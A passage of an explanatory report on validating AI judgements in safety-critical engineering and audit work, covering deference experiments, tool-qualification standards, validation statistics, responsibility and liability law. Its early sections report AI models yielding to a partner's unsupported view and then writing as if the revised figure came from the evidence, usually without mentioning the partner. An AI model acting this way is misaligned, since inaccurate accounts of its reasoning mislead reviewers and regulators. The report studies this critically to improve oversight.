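| GPT-6 Luna | 17% | 94% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% | 100% | 42% | 33% |
| Gemma 4, without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |

Most of the models resisted pressure from the client, the kind that worries the profession most. They changed their estimates less when a message hinted at a job with the client or a promotion at the audit firm, and they often reported the hint as a threat to their independence. The praise in the hints may explain part of this effect, because another message that praised the work also made the models change their estimates less.

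The partner's opinion alone had a much larger effect. When the partner told Sonnet that its estimate was too high, Sonnet lowered it by an average of 20% of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's, which would be about $220,000 for the unpaid debts. Opinions from colleagues and outside reviewers also changed some estimates in eleven of the twelve settings. Nearly all the changes by the GPT-6 models and Opus were towards the more cautious figure, while Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved in both directions.

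Deferring to a partner can be reasonable, since the partner may know something the associate doesn't. Wang's cases have no correct answer, so the experiment measures how far the estimates moved, not whether they became worse. No human auditors did the same task, so the experiment can't show whether a junior employee would have deferred less. Haiku's figures call for some caution because it also changed a quarter of its estimates when simply asked to confirm them.

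Models that revised an estimate usually wrote afterwards as if they had worked out the new figure from the case file, and most didn't mention the partner. This is worrying because anyone who reads the file later will see that the AI and the partner agree, and may count that as two judgements when it is only the partner's. Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to repeat physicians' diagnoses back to them, which creates the same false reassurance.

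Wang notes that regulators' guidance relies on human review to control AI in audits but doesn't address how the AI responds when the reviewer disagrees. Wang suggests telling the model to treat an unsupported challenge as a request for evidence, but hasn't tested whether this works. The instruction might also make the model reject good arguments. In the experiment, most of the models lowered their first estimates substantially when they were given documents that supported management's explanation, and a company would want to keep that responsiveness to evidence.

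The pump company could avoid much of the problem by saving the AI's first answer before anyone replies to it. An engineer who disagrees could then give the AI a document or a reason and see whether its finding changes, or overrule it under her own name. She should not be able to file a revised finding as confirmation if she got it only by telling the AI it was wrong.

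## What must be validated before an AI's judgement is relied on, and by whom?

Saving the AI's first answer shows what it found in one file before anyone influenced it, but not how often such findings are right. Somebody has to establish that before the company relies on the findings. Safety engineers have a procedure for software in general, called tool qualification, but it dates from when tools compiled code and ran tests, so it only partly fits an AI that judges hazard analyses.

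### What a tool error could do

A text editor needs less testing than a compiler, because a faulty compiler can put an error straight into the product. *Tool qualification considerations for tools supporting STPA* (Krauss, Rejzek and Hilbes, 2015) compares how safety standards handle such differences between tools.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sorts tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can end up in the product's running code. A T2 tool, such as a test generator, can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can create a defect. T1 tools need no qualification, but the user of a T3 tool must validate it or show a long record of satisfactory use.

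ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, also takes later checks into account. The company decides whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If so, the company rates its confidence that it would prevent or detect the wrong output. High confidence puts the tool at "tool confidence level" 1, which requires no qualification. Medium confidence puts it at level 2, and anything lower at level 3. Despite the name, a higher level means the company has less reason for confidence and needs more evidence.

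The aviation software standard DO-178C assigns each tool a qualification level from 1 (strictest) to 5, and its companion document, DO-330, sets out the requirements for each level. The level depends on what the tool does and on how critical the aircraft software is, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to D (a failure would be minor). Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, gives the levels as follows.

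| What the tool does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Could fail to detect an error, and the company uses it to justify cutting other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Could fail to detect an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, Pothon (2013) explains that aviation relies on several "filters" to catch errors, and that a tool needs stricter qualification if it lets a company remove one. None of these three standards is specific to infusion pumps, but the same reasoning applies. An AI that lists possible gaps for an engineer who still does her full review belongs in the bottom row. If the company stops having her read files that the AI has approved, the AI moves up to the middle row, even if the software hasn't changed.

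According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools, provided they were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced. That is a fair benchmark for AI too, but a company can apply it only if it has measured how many hazards its engineers miss.

### What a human check is worth

None of the standards that Krauss and colleagues compared requires engineers to qualify a hazard-analysis tool if they verify all of its output by hand. *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* describes the same principle for cars, where the rules apply if the work relies on the tool and nobody fully checks its relevant outputs.

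The principle is sound if the check works. Suppose the pump company wants no more than 1% of the serious gaps in its hazard analyses to get past both the AI and the engineer. If she catches 80% of the gaps that the AI misses, the AI can miss up to 5% of all serious gaps. If she catches 20%, the AI can miss only 1.25%, a quarter as many.

A company that doesn't know how often its engineer catches the AI's errors may assume the rate is high because she is qualified and has signed the form. It then rates its confidence in detecting errors as high and skips testing the AI, while the engineer assumes somebody has tested it. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and a check that weak would not justify high confidence.

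Krauss and colleagues also specify that the manual check has to cover completeness. The tools they had in mind stored and displayed analyses that engineers had written, so this meant making sure the software hadn't lost a row. When an AI writes or judges the analysis, checking completeness means looking for hazards that nobody has listed, which is most of the work of a hazard analysis. The check exempts the tool only if an engineer does this properly, and doing so leaves little time saved.

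Most of the standards in the comparison require qualification only for tools that support software development, so a manufacturer could argue that a tool for analysing the whole pump does not need it. Krauss and colleagues want companies to assess and qualify every engineering tool that supports the development of a safety-related system, especially safety-analysis tools. Testing does find faults. In a 1999 survey they cite, 44% of people who had qualified their tools found errors in development tools and 57% found errors in verification tools.

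### Qualifying the workflow

At a June workshop, Olivier Charrier of the software company Wind River asked whether an AI tool could earn credit towards certification without human involvement. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) worried that AI results are approximations and fit poorly with a process built on predictable tools. Suzuki's repeatable system suggests that engineers can solve part of this problem. Specifying the right output is harder. A tester can specify what a compiler should do with a line of code, but cannot list every hazard that a complete analysis of a new pump should contain.

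Siddique thinks standards should qualify the workflow instead of the tool, because an AI's hazard list may narrow an engineer's search without containing a false statement, and current definitions don't count that as a malfunction. The workflow includes the tool, the people who use it, the order in which they work and the time they have.

A company can partly close this loophole by requiring the AI to address every cause in the FDA's guidance, so that leaving one out counts as a tool error. But this requirement doesn't measure the effect on the engineer, so Siddique's main point still holds.

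International standards may soon cover AI tools explicitly. According to ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, the draft of ISO/IEC 22440, on functional safety and AI, has an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Siddique objects that the annex treats an AI's output as correct or incorrect and then covers whether people can catch the errors, but doesn't distinguish between ways of arranging the work. The committee could still change this before publication.

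Siddique suggests that outside assessors ask three questions about a hazard analysis:

- Which arrangement did the company use for each part of the work?
- If the AI produced the first draft, is there evidence that it was good enough for that?
- How many of the listed hazards came from the AI, with only light editing by a person?

A company that keeps records can answer the first and last questions. The second depends on a threshold that Siddique calculated from assumed figures, so an assessor has no agreed number to apply. A test of the whole process, with gaps planted deliberately and the company's usual engineers working to their usual deadlines, would be more convincing.

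Such a test is expensive and soon goes out of date. A result for three engineers may not hold for a new colleague, or for the same three after a manager halves the time they have. Testing the AI alone is much cheaper, because a computer can run hundreds of cases overnight. The company needs both kinds of test, because a good process can't make up for an AI that gets steadily worse, and engineers in a hurry can still be misled by a good AI.

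It can also limit the number of judgements that need this treatment. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* divides a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 pieces of work and chooses a form of assurance for each. An AI wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and the program had to pass 23 fixed checks before anyone used it. Established software calculated the stresses. They looked acceptable, but recalculating them on a finer grid hadn't shown that they were stable, so the decision went to an engineer. This is a single example run by the paper's author, but it shows how a rule set in advance can prevent a result from counting as a pass just because it looks acceptable.

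Fixed checks also have limits, because a program may perfectly apply a rule that leaves out part of what matters. For example, software can confirm that every hazard in the pump's analysis has a control listed next to it, but not that the controls would work on a ward.

### When two AI judges disagree

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines a way to decide which AI judgements a person should review. In its example, an AI in the role of an anaesthetist summarises a patient's risks before surgery. Other AIs, in the roles of specialists such as a cardiologist, write their own summaries from the same records. An AI adjudicator then compares the summaries and combines five measures into a score out of 100.

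| Measure | Weight | What the adjudicator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | The share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist also lists |
| Critical items | 30% | Whether the anaesthetist has missed any risk on a short list of dangerous ones |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% | Contradictions and vague statements |
| Prioritisation | 10% | Whether both put the risks in a similar order |
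| Actionability | 10% | Whether both recommend similar monitoring, preparation and reasons for delay |

The weights alone could hide a critical omission. Suppose the anaesthetist AI lists nine of the specialist's ten risks but misses a critical one. That limits its mark for critical items to 0.4, but with full marks on the last three measures it would still score 79, which counts as medium agreement. The design therefore caps the total at 69 after a major miss and sends the case to a person.

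Clegg and colleagues also want the severity of an error to depend on context. Describing a patient's oxygen level as "low" without giving the figure loses marks for specificity, but an anaesthetist may know exactly what it means for the operation, so the deduction could trigger a pointless review. Leaving out an equally brief mention of the cancer drug bleomycin could kill, because patients who have ever had it can suffer severe lung damage from the high oxygen levels that are routine under anaesthetic. In a hazard analysis, two rows with the same label may be a nuisance, while a missing row about pump height could lead to an overdose.

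The referral rule works only if the AIs disagree. If the anaesthetist and the specialist both overlook the bleomycin, the summary could still score 100. The experiments on shared errors showed that this is a serious risk when leading models judge the same material. The pump company could reduce it by sending an engineer a random sample of high-scoring files.

The score may also be unreliable. The adjudicator described coverage as a simple fraction, but its instructions didn't specify the calculation, and nothing ensured that it did the arithmetic rather than producing a plausible number. It also had to recognise that "SpO₂" and "arterial oxygen saturation" mean the same thing. Clegg and colleagues want ordinary software to do the calculations, and say that measures such as "factually supported" will remain hard to assure. They built the system to examine what a safety argument would need,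 and report no error rates.

### Why 92% agreement can be poor

Companies often validate an AI by its rate of agreement with an expert. That rate can be very misleading when nearly every file passes. If an AI and an engineer each approve 95% of 1,000 hazard analyses and agree on 92% of them, the AI has approved 40 of the 50 analyses that the engineer rejected.

| | Engineer approves | Engineer rejects |
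|---|---|---|
| **AI approves** | 910 | 40 |
| **AI rejects** | 40 | 10 |

The engineer rejected 50 files, and the AI approved 40 of those. Most of their agreement comes from both approving nearly everything. Even if each had picked files to reject at random, they would have agreed on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

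(0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

If the AI and the engineer had each approved half the files and still agreed on 92%, kappa would have been 0.84. Kappa depends strongly on how common rejections are, so the company should also look at the four counts, especially the 40 files that the engineer rejected and the AI approved.

Neither the counts nor kappa shows who was right. The engineer may have been wrong to reject some of the 40, and any of the 910 joint approvals could include a hazard that both missed. To find out, the company needs reference cases, which are files for which it has independent evidence of the correct answer.

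Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose testing the AI on private or newly written medical-device cases, which it is less likely to have seen in training. Experts would write a reference analysis for each case, and the researchers would record disagreements instead of forcing a consensus. They would then measure the share of reference hazards that the AI finds, the share of its suggestions that are correct, and the time experts need to review them. They treat the reference analyses as a baseline, not as the truth, because the experts may have missed something too.

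### How many cases are enough?

The company can then calculate how many reference cases it needs. If an AI misses a proportion *p* of hazards, its chance of judging *n* independent cases without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a miss, the smallest number for which an AI with a 1% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of missing none. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

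Each case has to contain a hazard that the AI could miss. If only one file in ten contains a serious gap, the company needs nearly 3,000 ordinary files to find 299 with gaps, unless it plants them. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* gives the same two figures for the related question of how often outputs accepted by an automatic gate are wrong. For that question, the company counts accepted outputs, so it needs about 500 files to get 299 if the gate accepts 60% of them.

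A manufacturer that approves thirty hazard analyses a year, with one serious gap in each, would need ten years of its own files for the first test and a century for the second. Thirty cases without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 9.5%. Counting each of the 200 rows in an analysis as a separate case would quickly produce a large sample, but the rows aren't independent. An AI that overlooks the effect of gravity may miss several related hazards in the same file.

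Good tools often fail this test too. An AI with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. The company can allow for one miss if it plans from the start to test 473 cases. It can't decide this after seeing the miss, because a company that keeps extending its tests until the AI passes will eventually approve a bad one.

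A reliable human check makes the task much easier. If the engineer catches 80% of what the AI misses, the company only has to show that the AI's miss rate is below 5%, which takes 59 clean cases. If she catches 20%, it takes 239. But the company then has to test her as well, ideally on gaps the AI missed, since those may be harder for people to catch than planted ones.

All these figures assume that the test cases resemble future ones and that the AI stays the same. For a judgement that the company will make only once, there is no series of similar cases on which to test the AI, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* rules out a statistical guarantee.

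### Dividing the work

Pothon describes how aviation splits validation between a tool's developer, who knows the software, and its user, who knows the job. The user writes down what the tool has to do. The developer builds it and tests it against detailed requirements. The user then installs it and checks that it meets the user's needs where people will use it.

Tool qualification is harder to apply to commercial language models. According to Krauss and colleagues, a user can qualify a tool alone only at level 5, the least strict, and needs the developer's records for the other levels. A pump company that buys access to a general-purpose model is unlikely to get detailed records of how the developer trained it. The company may have to limit the AI to a role where an error would do little harm, or do much more testing itself.

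The table extends the aviation split to AI judgements. It describes a sensible division of the work, whatever the law requires of each party.

| | Before use | During use | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | States the intended use, tests against it and discloses known weaknesses | Tells all customers about faults that one of them finds | Announces the change, repeats the tests and keeps the old version available |
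| Deploying organisation | Builds private reference cases and tests the AI and its engineers together | Tracks misses and overrides, and has engineers analyse some pumps from scratch | Repeats its own tests before switching |
| Reviewer | Helps write the reference analyses and learns the tool's limits | Judges each file, and records disagreements and errors | Reports changes in the AI's behaviour |
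| Regulator | Says what evidence it will accept | Inspects the records and compares incidents across companies | Says which changes need new evidence |

Updates may cause the most trouble. According to the software company MathWorks, IEC 61508 requires a company to qualify each new version of a support tool, though it can reuse some earlier evidence. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems (2025)* points out that this process is slow and expensive, while language models change quickly. A cloud provider may even change the model without the user doing anything.

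According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to Europe's rail-software standard advises companies to record the versions of changing models, data and outside services, and to consider keeping local copies. This advice is also useful for the pump company, which could stay on the old version until the new one had passed the same private tests. The company should also replace some of the test cases over time, because if it keeps adjusting its prompts to pass the same 299 cases, it will learn less from each pass.

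Regulators can see patterns that no single manufacturer can. If five companies use the same model and each has one incident involving pump height, each may treat it as bad luck, while a regulator with all five reports could recognise a shared weakness. A regulator could also keep a set of secret reference cases for small manufacturers that can't build their own, though somebody would have to pay experts to write and update them.

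An individual reviewer can't establish from her own work how reliable the AI is. Suppose she reviews thirty files a year, each with one serious gap, and the AI misses 2% of the gaps. It will miss one about every 20 months. If she catches a fifth of those misses, she will notice one about every eight years, and could honestly report that the tool has worked well for her. She can't calculate her own catch rate, because she doesn't know what she has overlooked, and she may not be able to tell that the supplier has replaced the model if the interface looks the same. A manager who has seen the test results should therefore sign for the decision to use the AI, separately from the reviewer's approval of the file.

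## Who answers when an AI-assisted judgement is wrong?

Suppose the pump company has done all this. A manager tested the AI and signed for its use, the AI recommended approving a hazard analysis that never mentions pump height, and the engineer signed the analysis. A nurse then mounts the pump too high, and the patient dies of an overdose. An inquiry can quickly establish who signed what, but deciding whether the engineer deserves blame is harder. Who has to pay is a separate question.

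### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: the person had some influence over what happened, could have foreseen the consequences, and acted freely. The first and third together amount to control, so the three conditions reduce to control and knowledge.

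The engineer formally had complete control, but her control in practice depended on what would have happened if she had refused to sign. If she could send the file back with a question, she had plenty of control. If her manager allowed ten minutes per file and reprimanded anyone who held one up, she could still have refused, but most people would blame her less and the manager more.

The engineer didn't know that the analysis had a gap, but ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have known. The FDA's guidance lists pump height, and a pump engineer should know the guidance, so the AI's failure to mention pump height is a poor excuse. She would have a much better excuse if the AI had summarised a failed valve test as a pass and the company's procedure required her to work from the summaries. Whoever wrote that procedure would then deserve more of the blame.

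Warnings don't always supply the missing knowledge. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. One of its operators testified that it produced many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, and that she had got used to them. Similarly, an engineer who receives forty trivial objections from an AI with every file could easily overlook a serious one about free flow.

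A person can also be responsible for an act under one description but not another. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical human resources manager, Herbert, who rejects a Black applicant, April, on an AI's recommendation. If the AI ranked her last because of her race and Herbert could not have found out, he may be responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that people who decide on an AI's advice need an explanation of it. That is right but incomplete, because an explanation that misrepresented how the AI reached its recommendation would leave Herbert just as ignorant.

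### How much choice makes people feel responsible?

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when an AI narrows their options. The 274 participants each watched ten short videos from a self-flying delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen listed six actions, but an AI had greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject them all.

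The correct action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with four or six. The single-option group was also more accurate, unsurprisingly, because the one remaining option was right in all nine videos that counted towards accuracy and people only had to accept it. Cutting the list from six options to four or two didn't measurably improve accuracy, perhaps because the AI always removed the least suitable actions, which participants would have avoided anyway.

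An engineer who can only accept or refuse an AI's recommendation is in roughly the position of the single-option group. Across the experiment, people refused every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn against pseudo-choices, which give the person something to click but no way to prevent harm.

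Yet the tenth video was itself a pseudo-choice, because no action would have prevented the crash. People with two or more options still felt more responsible for it than people with one, so feeling responsible is poor evidence of having had control. A company could probably make its engineer feel more responsible by adding a second button that does nothing useful. The participants were also amateurs at a simulated task, and a professional with a licence to lose might feel responsible even with one option.

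### When nobody seems to be to blame

Some philosophers worry that AI will cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. The manual describes what a machine will do, so someone who uses it as described has control over it and is responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that goes on learning after the sale upsets this arrangement, because neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour. Matthias's examples include a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and a system that looks for cancer cells in biopsies. Matthias thinks society won't give such machines up, and so will face harms for which it cannot fairly blame anyone.

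In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, as in decision support. Matthias dismisses the idea because the cancer system was meant for places without an expert, and says that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. Hospitals and manufacturers now routinely use AI alongside experts, so this objection is no longer convincing. A better objection is that the expert closes the responsibility gap only if she can tell when the machine is wrong, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment often could not.

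Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, replies that people are still responsible for their carelessness when a machine is unpredictable. An engineer who releases a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is to blame if it injures someone, even if she could not have predicted that particular accident. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only if everyone took proper care, and Königs criticises those who believe in such gaps for not specifying when this happens. He also thinks any real gaps would matter little.

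The first part of this reply covers most versions of the pump case. The company was careless if it never tested the AI, or if it tested it and ignored the results. If the AI missed nothing in 299 test cases and then missed pump height, perhaps nobody was careless. But somebody decided that a miss rate of up to 1% was acceptable, and the family can ask that person to defend the decision.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) goes further and argues that whoever starts an AI system remains in control of it, because nothing would have happened if they hadn't started it. But this shows only that the person contributed to the harm. The nurse who switched on the pump also contributed, but few people would blame her for a mistake in the hazard analysis.

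A different solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people could do this for harm caused by AI simply by saying that they do. The engineer's signature looks like an act of this kind. It can make her accountable for the approval, but it doesn't settle whether she deserves blame, because she may have lacked control or knowledge when she signed.

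### When the nearest person takes the blame

When an AI-assisted judgement is wrong, people usually blame someone, often the person who worked most directly with the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. Here, though, the human operator protects the technology by taking the blame.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. American news reports concentrated on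 the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish argues that the certification rules helped put the blame on the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. The pump company would create the same problem if it qualified its AI on the condition that an engineer reviews every file. Any gap that got through would be the engineer's failure by definition, even if she never had enough time to find it.

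The question of who answers for an error can also arise in criminal cases. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, whom a camera had filmed looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The nearest person may still deserve some of the blame. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to react, and the Uber driver's whole job was to watch the road. The operator also doesn't always take the blame. Newspapers blamed the computer for the Therac-25 overdoses, which Elish suggests was partly because investigators had months to find the software error before the story came out. Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

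*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 780 people read about a hospital AI that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, a nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital's board. Their ratings hardly depended on whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or only stepped in when necessary. The ratings for the nurse, the IT staff and the board changed clearly only when the nurse had no part in the decision.

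The second experiment also varied how well the hospital had set up the system. In the bad version, the AI didn't reliably respond to the considerations people would think decisive, and nobody answerable for it properly understood what it could do. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible in this version, but they didn't hold the nurse any less responsible. This supports Elish only in part, because participants were willing to blame the organisation as well as the nurse. A hospital that gives a nurse a veto she has no time to use may make her look as responsible as if she had approved every decision.

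### What jurors think of a disagreement

A reviewer who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong leaves a damaging record. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 experiment on how jurors might see it. Each of the 1,334 adults who took part read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Some also learned one of the AI's error rates. The table shows how often people sided with the patient, with figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

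| What people were told | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

People judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI had flagged the missed finding. When the AI had made the same mistake, this neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed the defence. Knowing the error rates made people more lenient about the missed brain bleed and, to a lesser extent, the missed cancer.

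Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suggested to Brown University that people think of AI as magic and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that AI makes errors. This could explain the effect of the 50% false-alarm rate, but not so well that of the 1% figure, which describes an extremely reliable AI. People may have reasoned instead that if such a good system missed a bleed, it must have been hard to see.

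A second experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in March, tested whether perceived liability depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

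Judging a case before seeing the AI's output may therefore protect a professional in court as well as protect her judgement. But the radiologist who judged first also looked at the scan twice, and jurors may have rewarded the extra effort rather than her independent judgement. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the study, leaves both explanations open. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the experiment also does not show whether a second reading helps when the AI has missed the problem too.

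Real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses and argue with one another, so nobody should expect the same percentages in a courtroom. Most malpractice claims never reach trial, though when the two sides settle, they probably consider what a jury would do.

### Who pays?

The professional, her employer or the maker of the AI can be liable. A professional is liable for negligence if she took less care than others in her field ordinarily take and this harmed someone. Her employer usually has to pay for her negligence at work, and can also be negligent itself, for instance by buying an AI it never tested. A maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* reports that in Europe radiologists are liable if they are at fault, while liability for defects in medical equipment does not require fault.

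*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) divides liability in much the same way, placing developers under product liability, organisations that deploy AI under negligence, and users under contributory negligence. Contributory negligence fits a reviewer badly because it normally means an injured person's own carelessness, which reduces or rules out their compensation. A radiologist who carelessly follows an AI and harms a patient faces an ordinary negligence claim.

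Killoran and Park describe a case from 2023, when families of patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth. The families alleged that the company had used an algorithm called nH Predict to refuse care that doctors had approved, even though it knew the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If that is true, it answers the charge that an algorithm made the decisions, but the company would still have to defend what its reviewers decided and how much the algorithm influenced them.

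Injured people may also struggle to prove what went wrong. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that opaque AI makes it hard to establish what caused an error, and therefore whether the doctor or the developer was negligent.

The EU has tried to make it easier to claim against manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace rules from 1985, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show a defect, harm and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it is due to apply to products that reach the market after that date.

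Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. They can also consider what a system learned after its sale, so a maker can't avoid liability just because the machine changed its own behaviour. These rules close much of Matthias's gap where compensation is concerned, but they don't make anybody blameworthy. A maker can't pay an injured patient less because a careless reviewer contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the reviewer or her employer.

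But an AI can be wrong without being defective. If a maker states that its AI misses 1% of serious gaps, a single miss hardly shows that the product was less safe than people could reasonably expect. The directive covers death, injury and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination in itself, so it will do little for a rejected job applicant or an investor who relied on a bad audit. The European Commission also proposed a directive on negligence claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, which leaves such claims mainly to national law.

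In the pump case, the family would probably sue the pump's manufacturer. If the pump was defective, the manufacturer would owe them compensation whether an engineer or an AI had approved the hazard analysis. A claim against the AI's developer would be much harder, because the family would have to show that a defect in the software caused an omission in one document, and that this omission led to the pump's defect and the death. The engineer is unlikely to pay anything herself, but she could easily lose her job.

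### Reasons to defer and reasons to avoid AI

A professional who wants to avoid blame has good reason to agree with the AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 US adults read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher ratings more favourable to the doctor.

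| Dose that the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while keeping to the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Following the AI therefore protected the doctor more than following normal practice did. Hindsight probably explains some of this, because a doctor who rejected the AI had turned down advice that proved right.

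Deferring to AI can protect a doctor from blame but harm patients. A radiologist who confirms every brain bleed an AI flags will never have to explain why she ignored a flag. But if half of the flags are false alarms, some of the patients wrongly diagnosed with a bleed may be stroke patients who then go without a clot-dissolving drug they need. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror studies, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI has become too costly for radiologists, and that patients face anxiety and follow-up tests as a result.

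Other professionals may avoid AI so that nobody can accuse them of ignoring its advice. This is probably a mistake if the AI is any good. Suppose a radiologist would miss ten bleeds without AI and six with it, and that the AI flagged three of those six. If every miss led to a lawsuit judged by people like those in the 2025 experiment, she would lose about 5.6 lawsuits without AI and 3.7 with it. If the AI flagged half of the bleeds she still missed, she would lose fewer lawsuits even if it prevented only one miss in ten. Refusing to use AI may even become negligent once most radiologists use it, because courts compare a radiologist with her colleagues.

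Employers can make it less risky to disagree with an AI. Besides having the engineer judge first, the pump company could ask her to write down why she rejects any of the AI's findings. A careful explanation would help her show an inquiry that she had done her job, though a lazy one would count against her. The company should also have the AI's false-alarm rate ready, and promise not to punish an engineer who overruled the AI for a sensible reason and turned out to be wrong. The AI's makers can take on some of the risk too, as a few already do for AI that works without human review. Whoever decides how many files the engineer must review in a day should sign for that decision, because otherwise hers may be the only name on the file if there is an inquiry.

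## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

The engineer's signature shows that she approved the analysis, but not whether she had the time and information to judge it. Several recent laws include tests meant to distinguish reviewers who could judge the work from those who only approved it. Most of these laws protect people who are the subject of a decision, such as job applicants, borrowers and patients, so they don't cover the pump company's hazard analyses. The company could still use the tests, which describe what a reviewer has to do in more detail than most engineering standards.

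Some of these laws require an organisation to have a reviewer. Others excuse it from certain duties if a person really made the decision, which gives it a reason to exaggerate how much judgement that person used.

### Oversight by design

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that filter job applications and those that serve as safety components of medical devices. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires developers to enable this person to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

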